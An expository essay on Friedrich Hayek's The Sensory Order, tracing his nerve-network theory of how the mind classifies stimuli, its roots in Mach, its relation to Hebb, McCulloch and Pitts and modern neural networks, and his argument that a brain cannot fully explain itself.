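# Hayek's The Sensory Order as an early connectionist theory of mind

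## Hayek, neural networks and spontaneous order: the background

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book of theoretical psychology, the economist Friedrich Hayek describes the mind as a network of nerve connections that sorts stimuli into classes and builds itself through experience. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a paper on the perceptron, the first well-known artificial neural network that could learn. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of AI in social research, points out that Rosenblatt credited Hayek's book in that paper. Nearly all leading AI systems are now based on artificial neural networks, and some recent readers of Hayek see his book as an early theory of how such systems work.

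### An economist and his book on the mind

Hayek came from a Viennese family of scholars and scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Friedrich Hayek*, he was born in Vienna in 1899, lectured in economics there from 1929, took up posts in London (1931), Chicago (1950) and Freiburg (1962), won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974, and died in 1992.

Hayek's best-known argument, made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), is that much of the knowledge a planner would need to run an economy well never exists in one place. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to travel half empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will soon be gone. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.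 Hayek's solution was the price system. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises and its users cut back or switch to substitutes, though almost none of them need to know why the price rose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry interprets Hayek as arguing that even a very powerful computer could not do the planner's job, because the planner lacks information that no amount of processing power would supply. The entry also offers a bolder reconstruction, in which some of the information does not exist until people trade, because there is no fact about what a price should be apart from what customers are paying. It cautions that Hayek may never have stated this explicitly.

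The idea behind *The Sensory Order* is older than Hayek's economics. Hayek explains in the preface that he first sketched the theory more than thirty years earlier, as a student who had not yet decided between economics and psychology. He felt at the time that he had the answer to an important problem, but he could not explain precisely what the problem was.

### The physical order and the sensory order

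Physical similarity doesn't always match perceived similarity. When a cellist plays a tune and then repeats it a few notes higher, every tone differs physically from its counterpart in the first version, yet a listener hears the same tune. The same vibration can also seem different to different senses. If the listener touches the body of the cello, the fingers feel as a tremor what the ear hears as a sound.

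Hayek gives both effects among his examples, and adds that physically different stimuli seem to produce the same sensory quality very often. He concluded that there are two ways of grouping the events around us. Physicists group events by their effects on other events, so two samples of light count as the same if they produce the same results in combination with other physical objects. The senses group events by their effects on us, as colours, tones, smells and so on. Hayek called these groupings the physical order and the sensory order, and they do not match item for item. The classic example is white, which an endless variety of mixtures of light rays will produce. The two orders also differ in shape. Wavelengths of light lie along a straight scale, whereas the colours people see form a closed circle, in which purple joins red to violet although no single wavelength is purple.

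Physicists had made progress by disregarding how things look, sound and feel, and by defining them through their relations to one another. Even a finished physics of this kind would not explain why those things look, sound and feel to us as they do, so Hayek gave that task to psychology. His own explanation was that connections among nerves sort stimuli. This division between physics and psychology is not quite the old contrast between appearance and reality, and Hayek would have preferred to drop the word "real" from scientific discussion altogether.

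### Neurons, symbols and connections

The nervous system works through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another along thin fibres. Hayek uses "stimulus" for the outside event that sets off a signal and "impulse" for whatever travels along the fibre. Nothing in an impulse identifies its cause. A blow on the eyeball, for example, makes a person see light because it sets off impulses in the visual nerve, just as light would. Where one neuron meets the next, an impulse can make the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition).

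These junctions also change in strength. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Nobel Prize's popular account of the work behind that year's physics prize, describes Hebb's hypothesis as still one of the basic rules for updating artificial networks.

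For much of the later twentieth century, the dominant approach to building or explaining intelligence was symbolic rather than based on the nervous system. On this view, thinking, like an ordinary computer program, applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things such as "cat" or "John". Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* names the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor as leading defenders of the symbolic view of language. The Nobel Prize account compares traditional software to a recipe, in which someone has written down each step for turning ingredients into a cake.

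Connectionism is the rival view that knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections among many simple units, with no stored list of symbols and rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, the two views can be less opposed than they look, since some connectionists think that the brain's network, described at a higher level, is a symbol processor. Others think symbols were a bad guess about how the mind works.

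The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg (2023) sets out the technical core of the dispute in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*. Fodor and his colleague Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a set of active units has no structure. If one unit stands for John, one for loving and one for Mary, then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" switch on the same three units, so the network represents both thoughts identically. Giving Mary a separate unit for when she is the one loved does not help much, because once the network also has to represent "Bill hates Sally", nothing in the set of active units shows who loves whom and who hates whom. A symbolic system avoids this problem because its rules depend on the order and grouping of the symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn did not explain where the rules come from, which connectionists were best placed to explain. Von der Malsburg thinks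 that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does handle such structure, as its success at translation shows, and that it perhaps combines ideas from both camps.

Another difference bears more directly on control. The philosopher Barry Smith (1997), in *The Connectionist Mind*, observes that a program fixes the behaviour of a symbolic machine in advance, and that each symbol in it keeps a meaning a person can follow. A connectionist machine acquires its behaviour through training. A concept corresponds to a pattern spread over many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Smith concludes that engineers can understand such a machine well mathematically, but that it remains a black box to them at the level of concepts.

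### How an artificial network learns to sort pictures

An artificial neural network is a large calculation whose layout is loosely based on the brain's. Its units correspond to neurons, and each holds a number called its activation. Each connection between two units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. A positive weight works like excitation and a negative weight like inhibition. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple function f to the sum. Its activation is therefore f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …), where the a's are the activations of the sending units and the w's are the weights. The function may, for instance, return zero unless the sum passes a threshold.

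Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0.1 and two incoming connections. The first sender has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, which contributes 0.45. The second has an activation of 0.4 and a weight of −1, which subtracts 0.40. The sum is 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the unit stays inactive. Without the second sender, it would have been active.

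A network could be trained to sort pictures into cats, rabbits and elephants, the categories in Smith's example. Its input units take in the brightness of each tiny patch of the picture, its three output units each stand for one animal, and layers of "hidden" units lie between them. The weights start as random numbers, so the first answers are worthless. The developers supply training data, in this case many pictures, each labelled with the right animal. They also choose a training objective, the measure of success that training will improve, which here could be how close the three outputs come to the correct label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism describes the training procedure. The computer feeds in a picture of a cat and compares the outputs with the label. If "rabbit" scores high and "cat" low, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction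 that would have raised "cat" and lowered "rabbit". The computer then moves on to the next picture. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds, and if it goes well, the network will also sort pictures it was not trained on.

A neural network can learn to group its inputs into useful categories without anyone labeling them with the right answers. It can do this with a rule like Hebb's, under which the computer strengthens the weights between units that are active together and weakens the others.

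Nobody writes the weights by hand in either case, or specifies which features the network should detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, training an image network tends to produce first layers that respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers that combine these into more complex patterns such as faces.

The same description covers very small and very large networks. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network, part of the work behind the 2024 prize, had 30 units and, according to the Nobel Prize account, fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. A large language model can have more than a trillion.

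### Spontaneous order, and two questions

A spontaneous order arises when elements follow rules and adjust to one another, without anyone arranging them. For example, the speakers of a language follow shared habits and adapt to each other's usage, which produces a grammar and vocabulary that nobody designed.

In a 1964 essay, which Liberty Fund presents as *Hayek on Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek describes a spontaneous order as one "which is not made by anybody but which forms itself". He contrasts it with orders that people make on purpose, and he counts markets as spontaneous. A mind that builds itself through experience seems to be another example, and so, at least at first, does a trained network. The possible parallel with trained networks gives the history of *The Sensory Order* some practical relevance.

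Scholars disagree about whether Hayek was a forerunner of neural networks. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, in *How to Make a Class* (2021), credits him with the first systematic treatise on connectionism. Von der Malsburg names him alongside Hebb as a source of the idea that neurons which repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections. The philosopher Joshua Rust, in *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism* (2012), grants that the mechanism bears some resemblance to later connectionist theories but argues that Hayek was asking a different question and that readers have forced him into the connectionist camp. Hebb also published first. Hayek himself mentions that Hebb's book, with a theory of sensation similar in many respects, appeared when his own was practically finished. The answer also depends on what "forerunner" means, since a book can resemble a later invention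 without having influenced anyone who worked on it.

If Hayek was a forerunner, can we infer anything from that about whether developers can control what an AI system learns? Developers choose the training data and the training objective, so they plainly shape the general character of a network. Detailed control would mean deciding the particular parts and states of the system. Hayek denied that a planner could have this control over an economy, because the planner could never gather the necessary knowledge. A developer's position is different in at least one way, since every weight of the network is in a file the developer can open. But the inner workings of these models "remain poorly understood", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

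## How a network of nerves comes to classify: the theory from 1920 to 1952

### A student's objection to Mach

Hayek's theory began as an objection to Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher who also worked on perception. Hayek read psychology in Vienna in 1919 and 1920 without much guidance, and he learned most from Mach. Mach begins *The Analysis of Sensations*, first published in 1886, by remarking how far the success of physics had spread physical ways of thinking to other sciences. He proposed putting physics and psychology on the same footing. Becchio (2011), in *A Note on the Influence of Mach's Psychology in The Sensory Order*, explains that Mach took colours, sounds and other sensations as the elements of everything, and thought of a physical body as a bundle of them. For Mach, studying how a colour depends on the light source is physics, and studying how it depends on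 the retina is psychology.

Mach had reached this view by dropping Immanuel Kant's idea of a "thing in itself", which lies behind the things we perceive and which we can think about but never know. Mach read Kant in his father's copy. According to the recollection that Becchio quotes, he was outdoors on a bright summer day two or three years later when it struck him that the thing in itself was superfluous.

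Hayek had a very similar experience while reading Mach. Mach's studies showed how much of perception, such as the recognition of a melody, depends on relations. Hayek suddenly saw that if this analysis were carried through consistently, relations would explain all of perception, and Mach's basic sensations would be what Hayek called "superfluous and otiose".

Because Hayek rejected Mach's view that sensations are the elements of the world, he had to explain where they come from. He gave his answer in a student paper of 1920, which he did not publish at the time. It appears in English, as "Contributions to a Theory of How Consciousness Develops", in the University of Chicago Press' *The Sensory Order and Other Writings on the Foundations of Theoretical Psychology* (2017). In a sentence from the early draft that he translated for the 1952 book, Hayek argued that the nervous system first retains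 connections, and that an impulse becomes a sensation only because of those connections. This reversed the usual view that we first have sensations and memory then preserves them. He thought the paper already contained the whole principle of the later theory. He put it away for what he expected to be a few years.

How much of this was new is debatable. Smith thinks the central doctrines of Hayek's psychology come directly from Mach, who already held that sensations differ from other elements in how they relate to the rest. But Mach kept sensations as his building blocks, and in Smith's view this stops him just short of connectionism. Hayek went further by building mental qualities out of events in nerves, which are not themselves mental. In another respect Hayek was less radical than Mach, who regarded even space, time and causality as by-products of the mind's search for economy. Hayek trusted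 physics as a guide to the nervous system. Near the end of the 1952 book, in a passage that Becchio quotes, he writes that Mach's psychology suggested his theory and that his theory refutes Mach's philosophy. If there are no basic sensations, the world cannot consist of them, and we have to believe in a physical world that differs from the one our senses present.

### What a quality consists of

In the first chapter of *The Sensory Order*, Hayek argues that a quality such as red or sweet consists entirely of the ways its effects differ from those of other qualities. This is the most philosophical part of the theory, and the rest of the book depends on it.

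Hayek begins by arguing that the effect of a nerve impulse depends on where its fibre leads, not on a special quality in the impulse. The evidence suggested to him that impulses are all alike, at least within one sense. If a surgeon cut two sensory fibres and joined the lower part of each to the upper part of the other, Hayek expected both to go on working, each producing the effects the other used to produce. The German physiologist Johannes Müller had argued in 1838 that a sensation depends on which nerve fibre carries the impulse, whatever set the impulse off. Many later readers, partly because of his wording, took him to mean that each kind of nerve carries its own kind of impulse, so that the quality of the sensation travels along the fibre. Hayek thought this reading brought back the mistake Müller had wanted to correct.

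Hayek then defines two qualities as the same if they have the same effects on other mental events and on behaviour in all circumstances, and as similar if they have the same effects in only some circumstances. Similarity therefore comes in degrees and kinds, and one quality can resemble two others that don't resemble each other. The effects he has in mind include events inside the brain, such as the images and expectations that a colour calls up. Hayek differs here from the behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to study only outward responses to stimuli.

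For evidence, Hayek turns to similarities between qualities of different senses. People trying to explain how two colours differ soon run out of colour words and call one warmer, heavier or louder. They call tones bright, rough or thick. The German word *hell*, which now means bright, originally applied to sounds. Hayek thought such expressions were more than figures of speech, because experiments had found that different people tend to match the same pairs of qualities. He cites the psychologist Erich von Hornbostel, who wrote that even people who think it nonsense to look for a tone as bright as the smell of lilac can find one once they try. In another study, people applied words such as "gritty", "hollow" and "luscious" to musical intervals, which are relations between notes rather than single notes.

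These likenesses also lead us to expect certain qualities together. We are a little surprised when a red object turns out to be very cold, and shocked when a fruit that smells delicious tastes vile. Hayek concluded that all the senses belong to one order, so closely connected that a full description of any one quality would have to refer to all the others.

The evidence supports the claim that qualities are densely related to one another, but it does not show that they consist only of these relations, because red could resemble warmth and still have some character of its own. Hayek argues separately for the stronger claim, using an example from the scientist C. E. K. Mees. Mees imagined an investigator, deaf from birth, who comes across a man playing the violin and, by measuring vibrations in the air, eventually learns the whole theory of musical form. Mees thought the investigator would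 still have missed the truth about sound, because he would have no idea what it is to hear.

Hayek replied that the deaf investigator would have learned more than Mees allowed. To work out the theory of music, he would have to discover which frequencies musicians treat as the same note, which combinations they prefer, and which sequences they accept as equivalent, all of which are facts about how music sounds to people. Hayek granted that the deaf man could never learn everything a hearing person knows, since the differences among sounds are too numerous to list. But he denied that anything beyond those differences could raise a scientific question. An "absolute" quality that made no difference to anything would leave nothing to explain, and he called it a phantom problem.

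This is a claim about what science can ask, and it won't persuade a reader who thinks that how red looks is a fact whether or not it has consequences. Philosophers still discuss the case of two people whose colours are switched in a way that preserves every likeness and difference. Hayek would have thought it meaningless to ask whether they see the same red. But his account of the nerves needs only the weaker claim that the relations exist and call for an explanation.

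### A net that keeps its shape when crumpled

Describing a colour by comparing it with tones and smells is circular, because every term of the comparison is mental. To avoid this, Hayek looked for a physical system with the same structure as the sensory qualities. If nerve impulses can be related to one another in exactly the same way as these qualities are, then explaining how the impulses came to be related that way also explains the qualities.

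Mathematicians call two systems with the same structure isomorphic. Hayek distinguishes this from likeness of shape. If only the connections between knots matter in a net of rubber threads, then stretching, twisting or crumpling it leaves it the same net, as long as no thread breaks and no new knot forms. So a nervous system whose order matches that of the colour circle need not contain anything arranged in a circle. Two knots can also have the same position in the structure, though not in space, if threads connect them to the same other knots.

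While building his argument, Hayek treated the order of the impulses and the order of the qualities as distinct but with the same structure. He ultimately concluded that they are identical and that a separate set of mental items would be redundant.

### The sorting machine

Hayek uses "classification" in a special sense. Events belong to one class, for a given system, if and only if the system responds to each of them in the same way.

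Hayek shows how little classification requires by imagining a machine that sorts balls, each a different size, into receptacles. The machine puts balls with diameters of 16, 18, 28, 31, 32 and 40 millimetres into receptacle A, and balls of 17, 22, 30 and 35 millimetres into receptacle B. Hayek stipulates that the balls in A share no property that the others lack. They form a class only because the machine puts them in the same receptacle. Similarly, the mixtures of light that look white form a class because of what happens in the viewer.

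A second machine, a simplified telephone exchange, more closely resembles a nervous system. Each incoming wire connects to a particular bell. Signals that ring the same bell belong to the same class, although signals differ only in the wire on which they arrive.

Sensory qualities are more complex than this, since a sound can be high, loud and unpleasant all at once, so Hayek adds to what his machines can do. If the ball machine flashes coloured lights, one ball can set off both a red and a green light and so belong to two classes. The response can also depend on which balls go in together. A ball that produces green by itself might help to produce blue when combined with certain others. Finally, the responses of one machine can serve as the inputs of another, which sorts them again. Hayek considered this repeated sorting at successive levels the most important feature of the nervous system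 as a sorting device.

Hayek's theory does not depend on what the elements of the network are made of. Fireflies, birds, toy balloons and aeroplanes can all move in the same pattern, and an adding machine need not be made of steel. Hayek thought it at least conceivable that the order we call mind could be built from elements that were "electrical, chemical, or what not", provided that they could set one another off in the right order. Smith points out that this anticipates a central assumption of artificial intelligence research, but Hayek makes the remark in passing and gives no plan there for building anything.

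### How an impulse gets its following

The ball machine's sorting rule was built in. A theory of the mind has to explain where the mind's rule comes from, and Hayek draws on experience to explain this.

Hayek starts with a simplified nervous system and works up to the real one. At first he considers a single impulse arriving at the brain, leaves out movement, and treats the brain as if it had only one level. He also writes as if each individual started life with no connections in the higher brain, although he believed that individuals inherit many connections that evolved in the species.

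Hayek began by assuming, as most psychologists of the time did, that a connection forms between two nerve cells when they are active together, so that an impulse in one will later tend to produce an impulse in the other. He took these connections to run both ways.

After enough experience, a newly arriving impulse sets off further impulses, which correspond to the stimuli that have usually accompanied its own stimulus in the past. Hayek calls these further impulses the *following* of the first. In his theory, two impulses belong to the same class to the extent that they have the same following. If their followings are identical, the impulses have the same effects on everything else in the brain, so by the argument of the first chapter they are the same quality. The qualities are similar if the followings partly overlap, and altogether different if nothing overlaps.

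A small example shows how likeness can change without any change in the stimuli. Suppose that the following of impulse *a* is {*p*, *q*, *r*} and the following of impulse *b* is {*p*, *q*, *s*}. The two followings contain four different impulses and share two of them, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The following of a third impulse, *c*, is {*s*, *t*, *u*}. It shares one impulse in five with the following of *b*, an overlap of 0.2, and none with that of *a*. So *b* resembles both *a* and *c*, although *a* and *c* don't resemble each other.

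Now the stimulus that causes *b* repeatedly occurs together with the one that causes *r*. A connection forms between *b* and *r*, and the following of *b* grows to {*p*, *q*, *r*, *s*}.

| Pair | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| *b* and *c* | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| *a* and *c* | 0/6 = 0 | 0/6 = 0 |

The stimuli that produce *a* and *b* are physically unchanged, but the two impulses are now more alike for this nervous system. *b* has also become slightly less similar to *c*, although *c*'s connections are the same as before. The overlap index is added here for illustration. Hayek writes only of greater and smaller degrees of similarity and never puts a number on them.

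The index also leaves out the strength of connections. Hayek distinguishes connections strong enough to set off the next cell by themselves from "potential" ones, which do so only with support from other impulses arriving at about the same time. An impulse can therefore belong to a class more or less strongly, and he suggests that "evaluation" might be a better word than "classification" for what the network does.

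On this theory, the order of the senses resembles the order of physics mainly because physically similar stimuli tend to occur together. Light usually reaches the eye as a band of neighbouring wavelengths, so the corresponding nerve cells are often active at the same time and acquire many of the same connections. The resemblance is only partial, because other stimuli occur together for other reasons. Movement and sound have little in common physically, but they often have the same source. Some stimuli arrive mostly when the body is in a certain state, such as hunger, and their impulses then connect with the impulses that register that state.

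Complete overlap should be rare, since it requires two stimuli that almost never occur apart. As a young man, Hayek thought he had found an example in the pressure on two opposing teeth, because he couldn't tell which one he was feeling unless he touched them with his fingers. In 1952 he wrote that he could no longer verify this.

The theory also offers an explanation of why an animal that learns to respond to one stimulus will often respond to similar ones it never met in training, a fact psychologists had found puzzling. Suppose the stimulus behind *a* comes with pain. The impulses *p*, *q* and *r* are active at the same moment, so they too become connected with the pain. Later *b* occurs, which has never accompanied pain. It sets off *p* and *q*, and through them it tends to call up what *a* calls up. On this account, generalizing needs no special mechanism, because likeness and generalization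 both come from the shared following.

### Inhibition, and classes of classes

So far each impulse has only been able to add to brain activity. Hayek then introduces inhibition, which lets one impulse prevent what another would have caused. This extends the range of possible relations from sameness, through degrees of likeness, to outright opposition. He concedes that nobody had a plausible hypothesis about how experience would create inhibitory connections, whereas excitatory connections could at least be explained by the rule that cells active together become connected.

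In Hayek's theory, classes can themselves be grouped into classes, at successively higher levels. By the estimates he used, the outer layer of the brain contains about ten billion cells, but only a few million fibres lead into and out of it, so most of its cells cannot connect directly to a sense organ. Hayek suggested that many of them act as signs. Such a cell becomes active whenever any member of a certain class of impulses occurs, and it then stands for the class. Like any other nerve cell, it acquires a following of its own, so the class it stands for can be grouped with others.

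This lets Hayek account for relations, and so for the cellist's transposed tune. Suppose a cell becomes active when C is followed by E, but not for either note alone, and also becomes active when F is followed by A. It then responds to the interval, whatever the notes are. A sequence of such responses will be the same for both versions of the tune. Hayek concluded that recognising a melody and seeing a colour are the same kind of act at different levels. He thought abstract concepts form in this way too. The Gestalt psychologists, a German school, had emphasised that we perceive patterns which no single part contains. Hayek agreed, and thought the same question arose for the simplest sensations.

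Hayek shows that a network of this kind could contain a cell for every interval, and he thought it could reproduce any order whatever. But he says much less about how experience would build the right network. C–E and F–A need not occur together, so the basic rule gives no obvious reason why they should become connected to the same cell. He allows two impulses to become linked indirectly if each has become connected, on different occasions, with the same third impulse, but he doesn't trace a single case from the first experiences to the finished connections.

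### Linkages, the map and the model

A theory that derives sensation from experience seems circular, since experience normally consists of sensations. Hayek avoids this by starting from a purely physical event he calls *linkage*, the most general lasting effect that a group of stimuli can have on the nervous system. The first impulse to reach an unconnected brain would have no following, and so no sensory quality such as redness or loudness. It would still leave a connection, and as connections accumulated, later impulses would begin to have qualities. This idea, already present in the 1920 paper, also implies that, on Hayek's view, the brain retains only connections between events and stores no images.

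New connections keep changing the qualities throughout life, but each one alters the general pattern less as the total number grows.

Hayek calls the lasting structure of connections the *map*. It records which kinds of events have gone together in the past of the individual or the species. He compares it to a schematic railway map, which shows the lines between stations but ignores the distances. The map is distorted, partly because our sense organs pick up only some kinds of physical events and lump many of those together. The stimuli also come only from the organism's own surroundings and, in many cases, from inside its body. The anatomy of the brain probably makes some connections easier to form than others, and lower centres have already sorted the signals before they reach the higher ones. No two people will have exactly the same map, but they can still understand each other, much as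 two walkers with different maps of the same region can discuss a route.

The *model* is the pattern of impulses running through the map at a given moment, and it represents the current surroundings. Hayek compares the map and the model to a war game, in which the position of the pieces means something only in relation to the map underneath. A hiss, for instance, may be connected with both steam and snakes, and those connections are part of the map. In a kitchen with a kettle on the stove, impulses already under way favour steam, and they are part of the model. The response to the hiss depends on both the map and the model.

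The map limits which impulses can follow which, and the passage of impulses slowly changes the map. Hayek compares this to a system of tubes bored into a yielding material, through which columns of a soft substance move. Where the pressure is high, the substance seeps through the wall and eventually opens a new channel.

Because every impulse sets off others that represent what usually follows, the model tends to represent events before they happen. In Hayek's description, it constantly runs through possible developments, including the likely results of the organism's own actions, and is corrected by new signals from the senses. An organism lives "as much in a world of expectation as in a world of 'fact'", even where consciousness plays no part. Hayek's theory of why things look red is therefore also a theory of how an animal decides what to do next.

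### McCulloch and Pitts, and Hebb

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts were also thinking about networks of nerve cells, and in 1943 they published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They started from the fact, also in Hayek's list of physiological data, that a nerve fibre carries an impulse either at full strength or not at all. They treated each cell as a threshold unit that a single inhibiting signal can silence. A unit with two inputs works like the word "and" if it needs both to fire, and like "or" if one is enough. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can carry out elaborate logical operations.

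Hayek knew that weak impulses can add up to set off a cell, which is the basis of such a threshold, and he used this to explain how a group of impulses can have an effect that none of them has alone. McCulloch and Pitts assumed for their main results that the structure of the network stays fixed, and asked what a given structure can compute. Hayek took it for granted that a network can do a great deal and asked how it comes to have its structure. Unlike them, he had no proof, but his account centres on learning, which is marginal in theirs. He knew some of McCulloch's work, since a footnote on feedback cites a publication of 1948.

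Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) is much closer to Hayek's theory, since it also builds perception out of connections between cells that are active together. Hayek writes in his preface that Hebb was technically far more competent, and that Hebb's book made him doubt for a while whether his own was still worth publishing. He decided it was, because he thought the wealth of physiological detail had kept Hebb from stating the general principles as clearly as one might wish. Elsewhere he calls Hebb's book the closest approach to his own theory.

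Hebb's rule differs from Hayek's in having a direction. If one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second becomes more effective. Hayek's rule requires only that the two be active at the same time, and it connects them both ways. Hebb also proposed how activity could outlast its stimulus. Cells that have often been active together form what he called a cell assembly, a group that keeps itself active for a short while. Hayek's model needs something similar because it has to represent a kettle that has stopped hissing. He thought that impulses might keep one another going in a circle, and he referred the reader to Hebb for an attempt to work this out. He also referred the reader to Hebb on the timing of impulses, which he considered very important but left out of his own account.

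Hayek adds the claim that an impulse's connections account for the whole of its quality. He believed that practically all theories of the time still attached some original quality to each impulse and let experience modify it. Viktor Vanberg, who edited the 2017 edition, describes a short letter in which Hebb acknowledged to Hayek that their approaches agreed in general direction. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, who had read a draft, saw the book as complementary to his own work but was sceptical of its main thesis.

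The 1920 paper predates both of the other works by more than twenty years, but it could not have influenced them because it lay unpublished among Hayek's papers.

### What is missing from the theory

Hayek did not claim to have a finished theory. He was satisfied with the opening and closing chapters but warned that the middle ones, which contain the mechanism, were "both more technical and more amateurish than the rest". He wanted to establish what would count as an explanation of mental phenomena and promised only an explanation of the principle, though anyone trying to build a working network from *The Sensory Order* would soon be stuck.

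Hayek describes the mechanism without mathematics. The neuroscientist Joaquin Fuster, who admired the model, called it "devoid of mathematical elaboration". The theory treats similarity, strength and support as matters of degree but doesn't define a measure for any of them.

Hayek also states no rule for changing the strength of a connection. He admits that practically nothing was known about how connections form, and he leaves open whether they involve a change in the brain's anatomy or some continuing circulation of impulses. The missing rule matters because, if cells that are active together always become connected and nothing weakens a connection, almost everything will eventually be connected to almost everything else. In the example above, *a*, *b* and *c* would all end up with the following {*p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, *t*, *u*}, every overlap would be 1, and the network would no longer distinguish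 anything. Hayek writes that the connections record the *relative* frequency with which stimuli occur together, which would avoid the problem. But a network can only keep such a record if some connections weaken while others strengthen, and he does not work out how that would happen.

The theory has no error signal for learning either, though it does have one for movement. When an animal reaches for an object, its brain compares sensory input with what it expected, and the difference guides the next part of the movement. Hayek took this idea of feedback from the new science of control systems, but in his account the difference corrects the movement and leaves the connections unchanged. The picture-sorting network described earlier improves because every wrong answer changes its weights in the direction of the right one. In Hayek's network, no answer counts as wrong in that sense. If it has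 grouped two stimuli that would be better kept apart, it will keep doing so until the two begin to occur with different sets of other stimuli.

Hayek never ran a simulation and only described his sorting machines, so he had no way to find out whether a large network that followed his principles would form useful classes. He did think that experiments on people and animals could count against the theory, and a chapter of the book suggests some. Heinrich Klüver, the Chicago psychologist who wrote the introduction, mentions two results that Hayek accepted would refute the theory. One was confirmation of Richard Semon's theory of memory traces, or "engrams", and the other was confirmation of Paul Weiss's "resonance" theory, which revived the idea that impulses in different nerves differ in kind.

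## Why Hayek thought a mind could be explained only in principle

In the last chapter of *The Sensory Order*, Hayek argues that scientists could improve his account of the mind but never complete it. He thought they could learn how minds work in general, but that no human brain could fully explain what a human brain does in a particular case, because such a brain would have to be more complex than itself.

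### Clocks and waves

Brains explain things, so Hayek's theory has to cover explanation. On his account, a person explains an event by building a model of it from classes the brain already has. The model shows which parts of the situation the result depended on, and what would have happened if one of them had been different. For example, someone who attributes a hiss to the kettle on the stove also knows that the hiss will stop if they turn off the heat.

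Because the model consists of classes, an explanation covers only features that an event shares with others of its kind, whether many of them or very few. Hayek calls an account of what a large class of things has in common an *explanation of the principle*, as opposed to an *explanation of the detail*. Most people know roughly how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speeds, but they can't tell from this how fast a particular clock will run or where its hands will be at a given moment. Hayek says the two kinds of explanation differ in degree, and with clocks any detail needed is easy to add.

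Physicists might know everything about how sea waves form and travel and still never be able to predict the shape of a wave at a particular place and moment, because there are too many variables to measure or handle. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, calls this a data problem, as distinct from a theory problem, in which the theory is too incomplete to give the answer even to someone who has all the data. Hayek thought people could keep pushing back practical limits like the one on predicting waves, but that the limit on explaining the mind was absolute.

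### The counting argument

Hayek based his argument on the claim that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. His simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond differently to many lengths.

Hayek measures the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a classifying device by the number of classes to which it can respond differently. Suppose that objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are heavy, round or magnetic. (The number ten is added here as an example, since Hayek uses only letters.) Ten answers are enough to describe any one object, but each property doubles the number of possible kinds, so a device that responds differently to each kind needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinguishable responses. With twenty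 properties it would need more than a million.

Hayek then applies the argument to devices that classify other classifying devices. Such a device must be more complex than the ones it classifies, by as large a step as before. A very simple device that either accepts or rejects each of the 1,024 kinds has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible settings, a number with 309 digits. A second device would need that many different responses to tell all the settings apart. Hayek concludes that a brain can explain only things simpler than itself.

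He also gives the example of a calculating machine that can show no number higher than 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that total, and 499,999,999 pairs that add up to the total just below it. Hayek stops there, but across all possible totals the machine can do 250,000,000,000,000,000 such sums, a number too large for it to display.

Hayek thought scientists could not get round the limit by explaining one mental event at a time, because in his theory each mental quality consists of its relations to all the others. A full physical explanation of one would therefore require a full explanation of the rest. He concluded that people will always have to talk about beliefs and purposes as well as nerve impulses, and called this a "practical dualism". *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* points out that he accepted dualism only in practical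 thought and scientific method, and denied that mind and matter are ultimately different.

Economists who follow Hayek disagree about what this means for their methods. *Scientific hermeneutics* (2008) holds that his reasoning makes it logically necessary to study human action differently from the rest of nature. Vanberg (2005), in *Austrian Economics, Evolutionary Psychology, and Methodological Dualism*, criticises that kind of separation and finds in Hayek's work a way to treat people's purposes as part of nature.

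### Earlier and later versions

According to Lewis's *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, Hayek first published the argument in 1943. He was attacking behaviourists and others who wanted to describe human action in purely physical terms. Lewis could not establish where the argument came from.

By 1952 Hayek had another argument available, from the biologists Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Joseph Woodger, who held that an organised whole has properties that its parts lack in isolation. Hayek used this idea to describe how mind depends on nerves but, as Lewis shows, kept using the counting argument to defend mental terms. If the organisation of the parts is what matters, a scientist could in principle explain the whole by describing the parts and their relations, whereas the counting argument rules out a complete explanation even then.

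After the book came out, Hayek worked on a paper called "Within Systems and About Systems" but never finished it. He told the philosopher Karl Popper in a letter that he had been puzzling for months over what we can say within a system and what we can say about it. In a passage that Lewis (2016) quotes, Hayek suggests that we may regard a classifying apparatus as "embodying a theory of the external world", which it uses to predict events. The problem of self-explanation is then whether a system using a theory can also state that theory in full.

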